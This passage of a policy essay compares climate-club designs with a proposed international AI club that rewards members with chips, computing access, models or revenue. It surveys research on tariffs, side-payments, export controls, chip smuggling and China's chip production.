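Many economists had proposed a different penalty, a charge on each imported product based on the emissions from making it. This seems fairer, since a clean factory would pay little. Nordhaus rejected it because it is complicated to calculate and puts little pressure on governments. Coal-fired power stations are a major source of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a charge on the carbon in its exports would hardly affect those power stations.

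A carbon charge at the border also has a different purpose from Nordhaus's tariff. It protects domestic companies from competitors who pay nothing for their emissions, while his tariff is meant to make governments join the club. All of an outsider's emissions harm other countries, including those from goods it doesn't export, so Nordhaus saw no reason to limit the penalty to the carbon in its exports.

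Bourany (2025) calculates in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* that the carbon-based penalty is much weaker. Making a dollar's worth of goods typically emits about 0.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a charge of $100 a tonne amounts to a 3% tariff. To match the 50% tariff that works best in Bourany's model, a club would have to charge about $1,250 a tonne on imports, more than ten times the carbon price its own companies pay.

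### What later models changed

Nordhaus chose which carbon prices and tariffs to test, while Bourany searched for the combination of price, tariff and membership that would most improve global welfare. A higher price makes each member cut emissions more but leads fewer countries to join. Without free-riding, the best price would be $130 a tonne. When countries can leave, the best club has a price of $110 and puts a 50% tariff on outsiders' goods. It includes every country except Russia and other former Soviet states, Saudi Arabia, Iran and Nigeria.

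Lowering the carbon price from $130 to $110 brings in several countries in the Middle East, South Asia and Africa. The fossil fuel producers would join only if the price were very low, so the club does better without them. No tariff on their goods would be high enough to change this, because a tariff can at most take away what a country gains from trade, and these relatively closed economies gain less from trade than they would lose from the carbon price. But a tariff on their oil and gas would work, because it cuts into the income they most want to protect. With that tariff, Bourany's club gets every country to join. A general penalty can therefore be less effective than one aimed at what a particular holdout values.

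This result is consistent with Nordhaus's failure to get wide membership at $100, since he tested no tariff above 10%. Together, the two models suggest that an ambitious club is possible, but only with penalties far larger than the few percent that made the original proposal look easy.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, asked how much depends on who founds the club. Their model covers 18 industries and 19 countries and regions. The founders commit first, and the others then decide whether to join. Members put whatever trade taxes benefit them most on outsiders, and outsiders may retaliate. For each group of founders, the researchers looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join:

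| Founders | Highest price with full membership | Cut in world emissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU and US | $53 | 18.6% |
| EU, US and China | $89 | 28.0% |

With all three founders, the club achieves 68% of the emissions cut that would be best for the world. With only the EU, the weakest founder, it achieves 33%. Governments achieve just 3.4% when they add the best possible border taxes to their existing tariffs without offering to lift them in return for climate action. Border taxes do so little partly because they miss goods that aren't traded, and partly because they are based on a national average for each industry, so a foreign company gains nothing by cleaning up its own factory. The same kind of tax is about ten times as effective, even with the EU as the only founder, when a government can escape it by changing its policy.

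All of this depends on the cost of cutting emissions, which changes over time. *Climate Club Futures* (Nordhaus, 2021) extended the original model from one period to many. In that model, trade penalties alone could not sustain very deep cuts because the cuts were too expensive, and rapid progress in clean technology alone could not because countries would still free-ride. Together, they could meet the world's climate goals. A club may therefore achieve more by funding research that lowers the cost of compliance than by raising its penalties again.

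### Retaliation

The most serious objection to Nordhaus's club is that outsiders would retaliate with their own tariffs. Nordhaus proposed changing international trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg don't find this promise not to retaliate credible, since countries keep their tariffs low only because they expect others to do the same. They also point out that the model has all countries consent to the ban before the club starts, so a club meant to work without universal agreement would need it for its most contentious rule.

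The damage from retaliation depends on the club's size. According to the Berlin School of Economics, Hagen and Schneider (2021) found that if trading partners retaliate, sanctions help only when the club is already large enough before it introduces them. In a smaller club, sanctions can reduce cooperation, and even a club that grows may lose heavily from disrupted trade. In Bourany's model, retaliation makes leaving more tempting when the carbon price is high and tariffs are moderate, but a large club can threaten a trade war so costly to outsiders that they all join.

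Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's club succeeds despite retaliation because its founders are large and commit in advance. Those founders, the EU, the United States and China, together produced about 58% of world output in 2013. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, no country commits first, and each has to guess what the rest will do. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's more optimistic model does not rebut this one, because it assumes that the founders commit, and persuading them to do so is much of the problem.

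*Climate clubs in the laboratory* (Casari and Tavoni, 2024) tested a club with retaliation on 315 students at the University of Bologna. The students played in groups of three, with one representing a large country, one a medium country and one a small country. In each of 30 rounds, a player could keep 12 points or contribute them. The large player's contribution gave 8 points to everyone in the group, the medium player's gave 6 and the small player's gave 4. Each player did better by keeping the points, but the group gained when the large or medium player contributed.

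In the club version, players could also sign a treaty, which took effect only if at least two signed. Signatories had to contribute and to fine anyone who did not. Each fine took 1 point from the signatory who imposed it and 2 points from a large player, 5 from a medium one or 8 from a small one. The target could pay to retaliate. Other versions allowed conditional contributions or fines but did not tie the two together.

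Players cooperated more with the club than when contributions were voluntary, but their total earnings were no higher. Fines and counter-fines used up points. The small player's contribution also took exactly as many points from that player as it gave to the group, so persuading that player to contribute did not raise the total. The experiment was deliberately harsher than Nordhaus's model, in which a tariff enriches the country that charges it. The result is still a reason not to judge a club by how many members it has.

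Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment suggests a partial remedy. In some of their games, trade was linked to the public good only if enough players voted for the link, rather than whenever any one player wanted it. They set the required majority at the tipping point, so that once the vote passed, everyone else also gained by joining. Groups linked the two issues less often under this rule, but they succeeded more often when they did, and earned more overall. A minimum participation clause can therefore also reduce the risk of starting a trade war that the club is too small to win.

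### The clubs that governments have actually built

No existing climate agreement combines a common carbon price with a general tariff on outsiders. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, launched a Climate Club in 2022 that has neither and mainly helps governments cooperate on cutting emissions from heavy industry. In Nordhaus's model, a club without a tariff attracts no members, but only because it requires expensive cuts. The G7's club can attract members because it requires much less, so its membership is no evidence that a club requiring expensive cuts could do without penalties.

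Agreeing on a common carbon price would be hard. The Niskanen Center's *Potential challenges to a climate club* notes that estimates of the social cost of carbon depend on a government's judgement about how much weight to give future damage. Countries' interests also differ. With a global social cost of $25, Nordhaus calculated that the best common price would be $14 for China, $28 for the United States and $38 for the EU. In a role-playing exercise that the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran and described in *Power and Planet*, the G7 and its partners avoided the issue by having each club member set up its own carbon charge at the border and exempt the others.

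The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, or CBAM, is the closest thing to a penalty now in force. It makes importers of certain goods, including steel, cement and fertiliser, pay for the emissions from producing them, as European producers do. Any carbon price already paid abroad is deducted. *How to navigate the EU's CBAM trilemma* explains that the CBAM's main purpose is to equalise carbon prices across the border. But EU institutions have repeatedly said they also want it to prompt other countries to adopt climate policies as strict as Europe's.

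The deduction gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon themselves. If a steelmaker must pay for its carbon anyway, its government would rather collect the money than leave it to the EU. Brazil passed a law for a national carbon market in 2024 and Turkey did so in 2025, both after the EU had adopted the charge. Both countries had been considering such markets for years, so the timing alone does not show that the charge led to the laws. The incentive also applies only to what a country sells to Europe. A government could get the deduction by pricing carbon in a few export industries but not in its power stations. Nordhaus saw this weakness in charges of this kind.

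The EU's design reflects trade law as well as economics. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid a country to treat one trading partner worse than another, and a tariff on everything an outsider sells is much harder to defend than a charge that imposes the same carbon price on foreign and domestic goods. Bourany finds that the charge loses most of its power to recruit members if the law requires the two prices to be equal. Nordhaus accepted that the uniform tariff breaks existing rules. He preferred amending them openly to stretching an obscure exception, which he argued would make the club look illegitimate. Barrett and Dannenberg describe the WTO's position as ambiguous, though past rulings suggest that it would treat a joint effort more favorably than one country acting alone.

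Nordhaus also warned that a club could damage the open trading system, which took decades to build. A government that wants to protect its own industry could present an ordinary tariff as a climate measure. He proposed reserving club tariffs for especially grave threats and using them only if the benefits clearly justify the danger to trade.

### Paying states to join

A club can pay outsiders to join instead of threatening them. Sælen (2016) simulated such a club in *Side-payments*. The model has 141 actors, with the EU counted as one, and each member spends 1% of its national income on cutting emissions. A few enthusiastic founders start the club. An outsider joins if the members can cover its net cost of joining and still gain from its emission cuts.

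The result depended on how much the world gained from cutting emissions, who founded the club, and whether later members helped to pay. The table shows the share of world emissions the club eventually covered.

| Founders | Benefits twice the costs, founders pay | Benefits twice the costs, all members pay | Benefits three times the costs, founders pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Club collapses | Club collapses | 67% |
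| US and EU | Club collapses | 95% | 87% |
| US, EU and China | 85% | 95% | 95% |

When benefits were three times the costs and all members paid, every group of founders in the study reached almost the whole world. In the case where the three founders reached 85%, they paid out a large sum, $115 billion a year, or about 0.26% of their combined national income. Some payments would also be hard to defend at home, because the model can have poorer countries pay richer ones. When Sælen ruled this out in the case where all members paid and benefits were twice the costs, the club founded by the United States and the EU collapsed.

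A theoretical model by Dutta and Mateen (2025) supports the idea that payments can enlarge a club. Without payments, the club has at most three members. If members can pay non-members, it grows to half of all countries, and if non-members can pay too, full membership becomes possible.

Nordhaus left payments out because bargaining over money can break up a club. Suppose three countries gain 300 together and share it equally, but any two of them can agree on a new division. Two could take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could then offer one of them a still better deal, and no division would last. A common carbon price avoids this because countries negotiate only one number. Sælen also cites the political scientist David Victor's warning that Western governments will not want to pay for cleaner energy in the countries they compete with most.

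Penalties cost a club less than rewards when the threat alone is enough, because a club that pays free-riders to join must keep paying for as long as it wants them to stay. Penalties are also stronger in trade. Barrett and Dannenberg note that tariffs are already low in most of the world, so a club can threaten far more by raising them than it can offer by lowering them. But once a state has joined, a reward has the advantage that the club can stop paying it if the state breaks the rules.

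Clubs can also combine methods. Sælen reports that a companion study with the same model tested both members-only benefits, such as easier access to one another's markets, and promises by existing members to cut emissions more if another country joined. Neither was likely to achieve much alone, but together they could substantially increase cuts under a fairly wide range of conditions. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes tariffs on non-members and on members that fall behind, together with funds open only to developing countries in the club. Developing countries with low emissions would get more time and could face lower tariffs, but the largest emitters would get no such concessions.

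The order of rewards and penalties also matters. In the model in *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, the best policy uses only rewards while few are cooperating, then switches to penalties once cooperation reaches a certain level. This agrees with the finding that sanctions backfire when a small club uses them. According to the article, governments probably could not follow the policy exactly, because it is very difficult to punish anyone under an international agreement. But a new club can at least avoid threatening outsiders before it has enough members to make the threat effective.

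### What carries over to AI

An AI club, like a climate club, can ask for only as much restraint as its rewards and penalties are worth. This limit should ease in climate policy as clean technology gets cheaper, but it may tighten in AI, because holding back means giving up more as the systems become more capable. A reward that is large enough today could be too small in a few years unless safety methods become cheaper or the club offers more.

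A club that only refused to import unsafe AI products would resemble the EU's charge, since a developer could still sell a safe product abroad while running a dangerous project at home. Refusing chips to any state that does not regulate its developers is closer to Nordhaus's tariff, because it penalises the state for everything that happens on its territory.

Nordhaus could build a club around a single number, the carbon price, which makes the terms easier to negotiate and compare. AI safety has no accepted equivalent. The closest is a limit on the computing power used to train a model, as Scher and colleagues propose, but it does not measure how carefully a developer tests a model that stays under it.

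Climate and AI differ most in how the harm adds up. Emissions cuts add together (Sælen's model assumes that a club covering half of world emissions brings half the benefit), so Bourany's best club can leave out Russia and Saudi Arabia. The countries that stay out of a climate club are those that have the most to lose from restraint. In AI, those would probably be the states with the most advanced developers, which are also the states most likely to be indispensable to an agreement.

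Suppose ten states each host an AI project with an independent 5% chance every year of causing a global catastrophe. The risk in the first year is about 40%. If nine states stop, it falls to 5%, but if the tenth continues for 20 years, the chance of a catastrophe over that time is about 64%. The nine would gain little even in the first year if the tenth state's project were almost certain to end in catastrophe, or if their own engineers and chips moved to the tenth state.

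Nordhaus recognised that catastrophic thresholds would change the analysis. If damage became unlimited once emissions passed a certain level, many combinations of national cuts could keep the world below it. A club might then survive if one country left, but not if several joined and left at once. His model includes no such threshold, so its encouraging results for small tariffs do not apply directly to an agreement meant to prevent a single disaster.

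Geoengineering, deliberately altering the climate to counteract warming, is a closer parallel to AI than cutting emissions, because a single country could do enough of it to affect everyone. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2021), in *Governing climate geoengineering*, ran a laboratory experiment in which players who wanted less geoengineering could pay others to hold back. Such payments solve the problem in theory, but they had only a modest effect in the experiment, especially when several parties were involved. In the earlier example of ten states that all need one another, nine could easily afford to pay the tenth to stop racing, but the experiment suggests that they might still fail to reach a deal.

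## Offering chips and computing power to members

Nordhaus's climate club borrows its reward from trade, because members cannot keep a stable climate to themselves. An AI club has another option, since its members can share the technology itself. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish three things that a leading AI state could share, which correspond roughly to stages of production:

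- resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods;
- access to finished AI systems, through applications, connections that let other software use a model, or downloadable models;
- financial proceeds, such as part of AI companies' profits or of the tax on them.

A designer can judge a proposed member benefit by four tests: whether the club can keep it from outsiders, whether it can be withdrawn from a member that breaks the rules, whether the states that the agreement needs want it, and whether it avoids adding to the danger that the agreement should reduce. A published training method fails the first test because outsiders can read it too. Compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems, does much better on that test but raises difficulties with the other three.

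### Why suppliers can withhold chips

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip or the machines needed to produce one. O'Keefe (2024) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90% of advanced AI chips and that the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines that print them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The chip supply companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

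Chips are also physical goods that customs officers can stop, and fewer than one in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip. Belfield adds that a state can't prepare for exclusion by stockpiling AI chips, because each generation falls behind within a few years or even months.

Withholding chips requires the main suppliers to act together, so a small unanimity problem remains. If the Dutch government let ASML sell its best machines to everyone, export bans by the other main suppliers would soon matter much less. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned that Japan and the Netherlands might refuse further restrictions, or even lift existing ones, if Washington cut off its own allies. A chip club therefore needs the consent of about five states instead of every state, and some of the five already cooperate in the US-led Pax Silica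 grouping. Five governments can reach a deal more easily than 190, but each can still hold out for concessions.

Supplying chips is harder than withholding them, because two members cannot use the same chip at once and factories cannot always meet demand. In the free-riding example, joining leaves a state 5 worse off. If suppliers set aside chips worth 30 a year for members to share equally, the fifth member gets 6 and gains 1 by joining. The sixth gets 5 and breaks even, and the seventh would get about 4.3 and lose by joining, so the club stops at five or six members.

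The early members would also have a reason to keep others out. When a fourth state joins, each of the first three loses chips worth 2.5 and gains only 1 from the newcomer's restraint. A club avoids this by offering members permission to buy chips instead of a share of a fixed pool, though permission is worth little in a year when the factories have already sold everything they can make.

### Two designs for a chip club

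Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. An equivalent agency for AI would write safeguards for frontier training and check that states follow them. Members would regulate their developers accordingly, track their advanced chips, and refuse to export large quantities to any state that the agency had not found compliant. In return, they could buy as many chips as frontier development requires. An outsider could gain the same access later by complying, so states could join one at a time.

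Belfield would build the agreement in four phases. Suppliers would first give each advanced chip an identity and record its owner in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. They would then add random audits and a record of each chip's successive holders, so that investigators could trace a missing chip to the last company responsible for it. The third phase would add hardware checks on where and how chips run. Suppliers would make access depend on a state's participation only in the last phase. The first three phases also strengthen ordinary export controls, so suppliers have reason to carry them out even if there is never a treaty.

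O'Keefe's Chips for Peace would require the members that gain most from AI to share those gains, especially with members in the Global South. Recipients could choose among subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to help write the terms from the beginning, since China may offer technological aid with fewer conditions.

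| | Secure Chips Agreement | Chips for Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Members promise | To regulate frontier training, track advanced chips and sell large quantities only to compliant states | To regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and coordinate export controls |
| Members receive | Permission to buy large quantities of advanced chips | Access to chips and models, plus aid for members that would otherwise gain little |
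| Outsiders lose | Large purchases of advanced chips, until they comply | Chips, large amounts of cloud computing and high-risk models |

Belfield's version is cheaper for the suppliers, but permission to buy is of little use to a state that cannot afford a data centre. O'Keefe's version would benefit such a state but needs a sizable budget, and O'Keefe notes that arms control bodies have persistently struggled to get funding. Both designs rely on governments to regulate their own developers. O'Keefe concedes that this works best when private companies do most frontier development, because a government may be less strict with its own project.

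Belfield expects some states to resent the arrangement, as many resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty for dividing the world into states that may have a dangerous technology and states that may not. Large chip importers without effective AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might object most. The Emirati government already has licence-free access to American chips, so a club could no longer offer that access as a reward for joining and could only threaten to take it away.

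### The diffusion rule as a near-test

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a regulation that came close to a chip club. Earlier controls had, in the words of Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, drawn "a simple line" around China and a handful of other countries. The new rule covered the whole world and sorted it into three groups. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 18 close allies and partners could buy chips without restriction. Arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, remained cut off. For the large middle group, the limit depended on who was buying and what they had agreed to:

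| Buyer in the middle group | Limit, in advanced chips |
|---|---|
| Anyone placing a small order | About 1,700, without a licence |
| All ordinary buyers in a country together | 50,000 |
| The same buyers, if their government signs an agreement with the United States | 100,000 |
| A company with national trusted status | 320,000 over two years |

Cloud companies based in the United States or a close ally could apply for a broader trusted status, which allowed them to place up to 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country and up to 25% across the whole group.

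Better treatment depended mainly on security. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, lists secure ownership, strict cybersecurity, and checks on suppliers and staff among the conditions for trusted companies in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A government that wanted the higher cap had to align its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. Chips that went to trusted companies did not count towards the country's cap. A middle-group state could therefore gain far more chips by having one company meet American security standards (up to 320,000) than by signing an agreement (an extra 50,000).

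The rule had several features of a club. It set standard terms, some of them open to any state not under an arms embargo, and rewarded those who met them. But its conditions protected chips and models from theft and diversion, and included no safety rules such as requirements to test models or limit training. It was at most a test of whether offering chips can secure cooperation.

The new administration announced the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had downgraded to "second-tier status". India and Israel had protested at their exclusion from the top group, which also left out Poland, Portugal and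 Switzerland. Because the rule was repealed so early, we can't know whether the higher caps would have changed governments' behaviour.

Most middle-group countries had been able to buy chips without a cap, so they saw the offer as a loss. The Carnegie Endowment also pointed out that the rule included no stated way for a country to move from the middle group to the top one. An AI club would meet less resentment if its best terms were open to every state that accepted the same obligations.

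The quick repeal shows the risk of relying on one government's promise. A state that had tightened its own export controls in January to earn the higher cap would have lost that reward by May. A treaty among several suppliers would be harder to reverse, which would make the offer more convincing.

Suppliers could bargain with each country separately instead of offering standard terms. The Carnegie Endowment doubted that Washington had enough officials for this, since US officials took months to help broker a single deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Letting countries join on standard terms would spare suppliers dozens of such negotiations, but it would also give up some bargaining power. The Carnegie Endowment advised against specifying exactly which reforms would earn a country better treatment.

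### American chip policy at the end of 2026

A new American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removes most of the diffusion rule and makes two main changes, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). First, exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that the chips will end up in China. Qualifying American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt. Second, exporters need a licence to send chips anywhere if they know a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold for "significant" is the equivalent of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model that analysts use as a unit of computing power.

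The second change closes a gap in export controls that let Chinese companies rent time on the best American chips in other countries, even though they could not buy them. According to BIS (2026), the rule brings controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments.

The United States thus penalises outsiders as a chip club would, but offers no membership they can apply for. Whether a buyer needs a licence depends on where it is based, who owns it and where the chips might be diverted. A state cannot get the requirement lifted by regulating frontier AI. Letting states earn an exemption this way would be the main step from the present controls to Belfield's agreement.

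### Which states want chips

China is the most important buyer because a halt to frontier AI could not work without it. The evidence on Chinese demand is mixed. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reported that export controls had led Chinese buyers to avoid American chips even where licences existed. But ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put the foreign computing power China accesses remotely at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026. It forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but made that forecast before the November rule.

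Chinese companies evidently want the computing power, but they may be reluctant to build a business on chips that Washington could cut off again. Their government also has its own reasons to favour domestic suppliers. If so, the second and third tests conflict, because the more easily a club can withdraw a benefit, the less a wary state will give up to get it. Dennis and colleagues raise the same problem for poorer countries, which could become more vulnerable if they planned around a benefit that later disappeared.

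A club could ease this fear by limiting the grounds for withdrawal to breaches of its rules and requiring several members to agree that a breach had occurred. O'Keefe likewise suggests procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone. Such safeguards would probably make the offer more attractive to China than an American licence, but they would slow the club's response to real violations.

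Demand is clearer among states that are building data centres but make no advanced chips. India, for example, would probably have reached the diffusion rule's cap quickly. Many poorer countries need basic infrastructure more than chips. Dennis and colleagues note that about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and that only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. A government there might value money for power lines and cables, or the use of a data centre elsewhere, much more than the right to import 50,000 chips.

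### Selling chips or renting out their use

A club can offer computing power by selling chips or by renting remote access to them. Remote access is much easier to withdraw, because a buyer that breaks the rules keeps the chips it has already received. Dennis and colleagues point out that a cloud provider can grant, adjust or end a customer's access as needed, and that the customer does not have to invest in hardware first.

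Refusing to sell more chips still hurts such a buyer, though slowly. Suppose a member holds 5% of the world's AI computing power when the club expels it, and the world's total doubles every year. Without new chips, its share falls to 2.5% after one year and 1.25% after two. The shrinking share matters a great deal to a state that wants to compete at the frontier, but it does much less for safety, because the chips can still do everything they could on the day of expulsion, and better algorithms will let them do more.

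Giving members AI chips supplies them with the equipment whose use the agreement restrains, whereas exemption from the tariff in Nordhaus's climate club does not itself supply equipment that pollutes. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a state leave with both chips and models. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing technology can be dangerous even if nobody breaks the rules, because it can bring a lagging state close enough to the leaders that it decides to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

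Renting reduces these dangers because the hardware stays under the provider's control. One version would be a shared pool of computing power, which Dennis and colleagues compare to CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states fund jointly. A club could also sell members chips for everyday use and rent out the large clusters needed for frontier training. Belfield describes a related possibility, in which exporters limit how fast chips can communicate with each other, so that buyers cannot easily combine them into a large training cluster.

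A state that rents computing power depends on a foreign provider every day, while owning chips would give it some protection against sudden exclusion. Governments that want to build their own AI industry find rental the least attractive form of the benefit, even though it is the safest, and may accept it only as a supplement.

Under the November rule, data centres that already provided significant computing power to the companies it covers have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk restrictions on their own future purchases. Withdrawing even rented access therefore takes about three months when the providers are in other countries. It is also expensive for the suppliers. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a report on data from the chip research firm of that name, reports $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. A club's threat to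 withdraw access is more credible if members have agreed in advance who will bear such losses.

### Smuggling

In 2024, Belfield cited assessments that only a small and insignificant number of chips were reaching China illegally. SemiAnalysis now estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips smuggled into China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. The four AI buildings at Huawei's campus in Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, can power about 0.29 gigawatts of equipment, roughly a fifth as much. Nvidia's chips also do more computation per watt than Huawei's.

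Controls on one country tend to move smuggling to another. After the United States restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment predicted in May 2025 that further controls would push smuggling towards India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. The five countries that Washington added in November 2026 are in Southeast Asia and Latin America. Investigators in Singapore have been examining a suspected diversion of chips known as the Megaspeed case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that American lawmakers wanted to know whether US officials had mishandled the case.

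Generous exemptions also let buyers avoid caps on chip imports. Under the diffusion rule, each company in a middle-group country could import about 1,700 chips a year without a licence. The Carnegie Endowment noted that one buyer could set up several companies to get around this limit. Thirty companies could have imported 51,000 chips, more than the cap for the entire country, and none would have counted towards it. The Carnegie Endowment proposed lowering the exemption to about 300 chips.

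Outsiders can smuggle chips out of a chip club through whichever member guards them least carefully, so each new member that can import freely adds a possible route. This is a reason to make chip tracking a condition of membership, as Belfield proposes, and to admit states only once they can do it. But a club can enforce controls better than the United States can alone, because its members have something to lose if chips go missing on their territory.

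### How long exclusion can last

A state that cannot buy or smuggle enough chips can try to make its own. China is the only outsider close to doing so at scale, and its leading AI chip designer is Huawei. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's newest chips also have about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Together, these gaps mean that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia this year.

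Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. Its manufacturing partner cannot fit as many transistors into the same area as TSMC can, because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. Chinese replacements are unlikely before 2030. Huawei is compensating with larger chips and with systems that link 8,192 of them. It also plans to stack layers of circuits, but the technique won't reach its AI chips until 2030, about two years after Nvidia is due to start using a similar one.

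In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing power of Huawei's Horinger campus. They used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on its roofs, and from these estimated how much electricity the buildings could use. They then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They put the campus's capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest for AI. Horinger will probably remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

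Horinger is only one campus, so it is a limited guide to China as a whole. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed it. Hart reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. If each has half the computing power of an H100, which is Somala and Bye's figure for Huawei's current model, together they would provide about as much as Horinger. China also has plenty of electricity, which Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, see as a way for it to narrow the gap. Cheap power makes inefficient chips more affordable to run, but it does not increase the supply of chips.

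For now, Huawei is also a weak rival as a supplier to other states. Its total output for 2026 is equivalent to about 750,000 H100s, less computing power than Chinese companies were already renting abroad. The November rule threatens that rented supply, so China will probably need most of Huawei's chips at home. A state that refuses to join a chip club could not count on China for large numbers of chips in the next few years.

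Chinese models trail their American counterparts by much less than Chinese chips do. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the American lead in models at three to six months before the measures of November 2026 and nine months after them. Chinese developers stayed this close by using smuggled and rented chips and by training on the outputs of American models. While those sources were open, a four-year American lead in hardware produced a lead of less than half a year in capabilities. Washington and the American developers are now trying to close off those sources, but it is too early to tell how much the lead will grow.

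Even complete exclusion would become less effective over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes how the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, because hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more and more actors can afford it. Suppose an outsider has one twenty-fifth of the leader's computing power, similar to the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's. If the computing power needed for a capability falls by two-thirds each year, the outsider can match the leader's present capability in about three years. If it falls by half each year, the outsider needs between four and five years. Growth in the outsider's supply would shorten both periods.

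By withholding chips, a club can keep outsiders from the frontier for longer than it can keep them from a particular dangerous capability. It should also avoid promising members a fixed number of chips. The diffusion rule's cap of 50,000 chips for a whole country is already only about 4% of the capacity of Colossus 2, and it would shrink each year relative to the largest data centers.

If Somala and Bye are right that Huawei will not have closed the gap by 2030, access to the best chips should remain valuable to China until at least then. The suppliers could use those years to offer China access in return for verified restraint. If they use chips only to hold China back, they give it more reason to develop its own supply, and they may have much less to offer once it succeeds.

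## Offering models, safety research and AI revenue to members

A club that sells chips to its members gives them the means to build AI systems. It could instead share finished systems, safety research, or some of the revenue from those systems. Many states would find these benefits easier to use because they wouldn't need their own data centres. But these benefits are harder than chips to keep from outsiders. Anyone can copy a model or a research finding once it gets out, and the leading AI developers are only months ahead of their competitors, while the leading chipmakers are years ahead.

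### Four ways to share a model

Developers offer most of their strongest models as a service. The model stays on the developer's servers, and customers send it requests over the internet. A club could give members this kind of access, improve on it, or hand over the model itself:

| Form of access | What the member gets | What it keeps if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored service | Use of a model on the provider's servers, where the provider can log and filter requests | The work it has already done with the model |
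| Dedicated capacity | A reserved share of those servers, so that other users can't crowd it out | The same, since the servers stay with the provider |
| Early access | Use of a new model before outsiders get it | Whatever it achieved with the head start |
| A copy of the weights | The model's trained parameters, to run and adapt on its own machines | The whole model, permanently, though not later versions |

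The work a member keeps can be valuable. It may include software, research results and even a rough copy of the model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that users can clone a model by collecting its outputs.

A provider can also adjust how much it shares. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen suggests offering a narrow medical model instead of a general one, a model one to three generations old, or a current model that runs slowly or in only a few copies at once. A club could give new members limited access and widen it as they follow the rules.

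A club that hands over weights gives up this control, and the risk that outsiders will get the model grows with membership. If each of 20 members had a 2% chance per year of having its copy stolen or leaked, the chance of at least one theft or leak in a year would be about a third.

A service that the provider can cut off has the opposite problem, because a wary state may not trust the supply to last, as with rented chips. In June 2026 the White House gave other governments reason for doubt when it told the American developer Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its top models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. About two weeks later, on 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed the company to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’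 US organizations* (2026) reported that these were more than 100 American companies and institutions. Washington then dropped the restrictions and access returned from 1 July, according to Mitchell's *Trump Administration Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026), which also reported that many businesses had built the models into their products before losing them with little notice or explanation.

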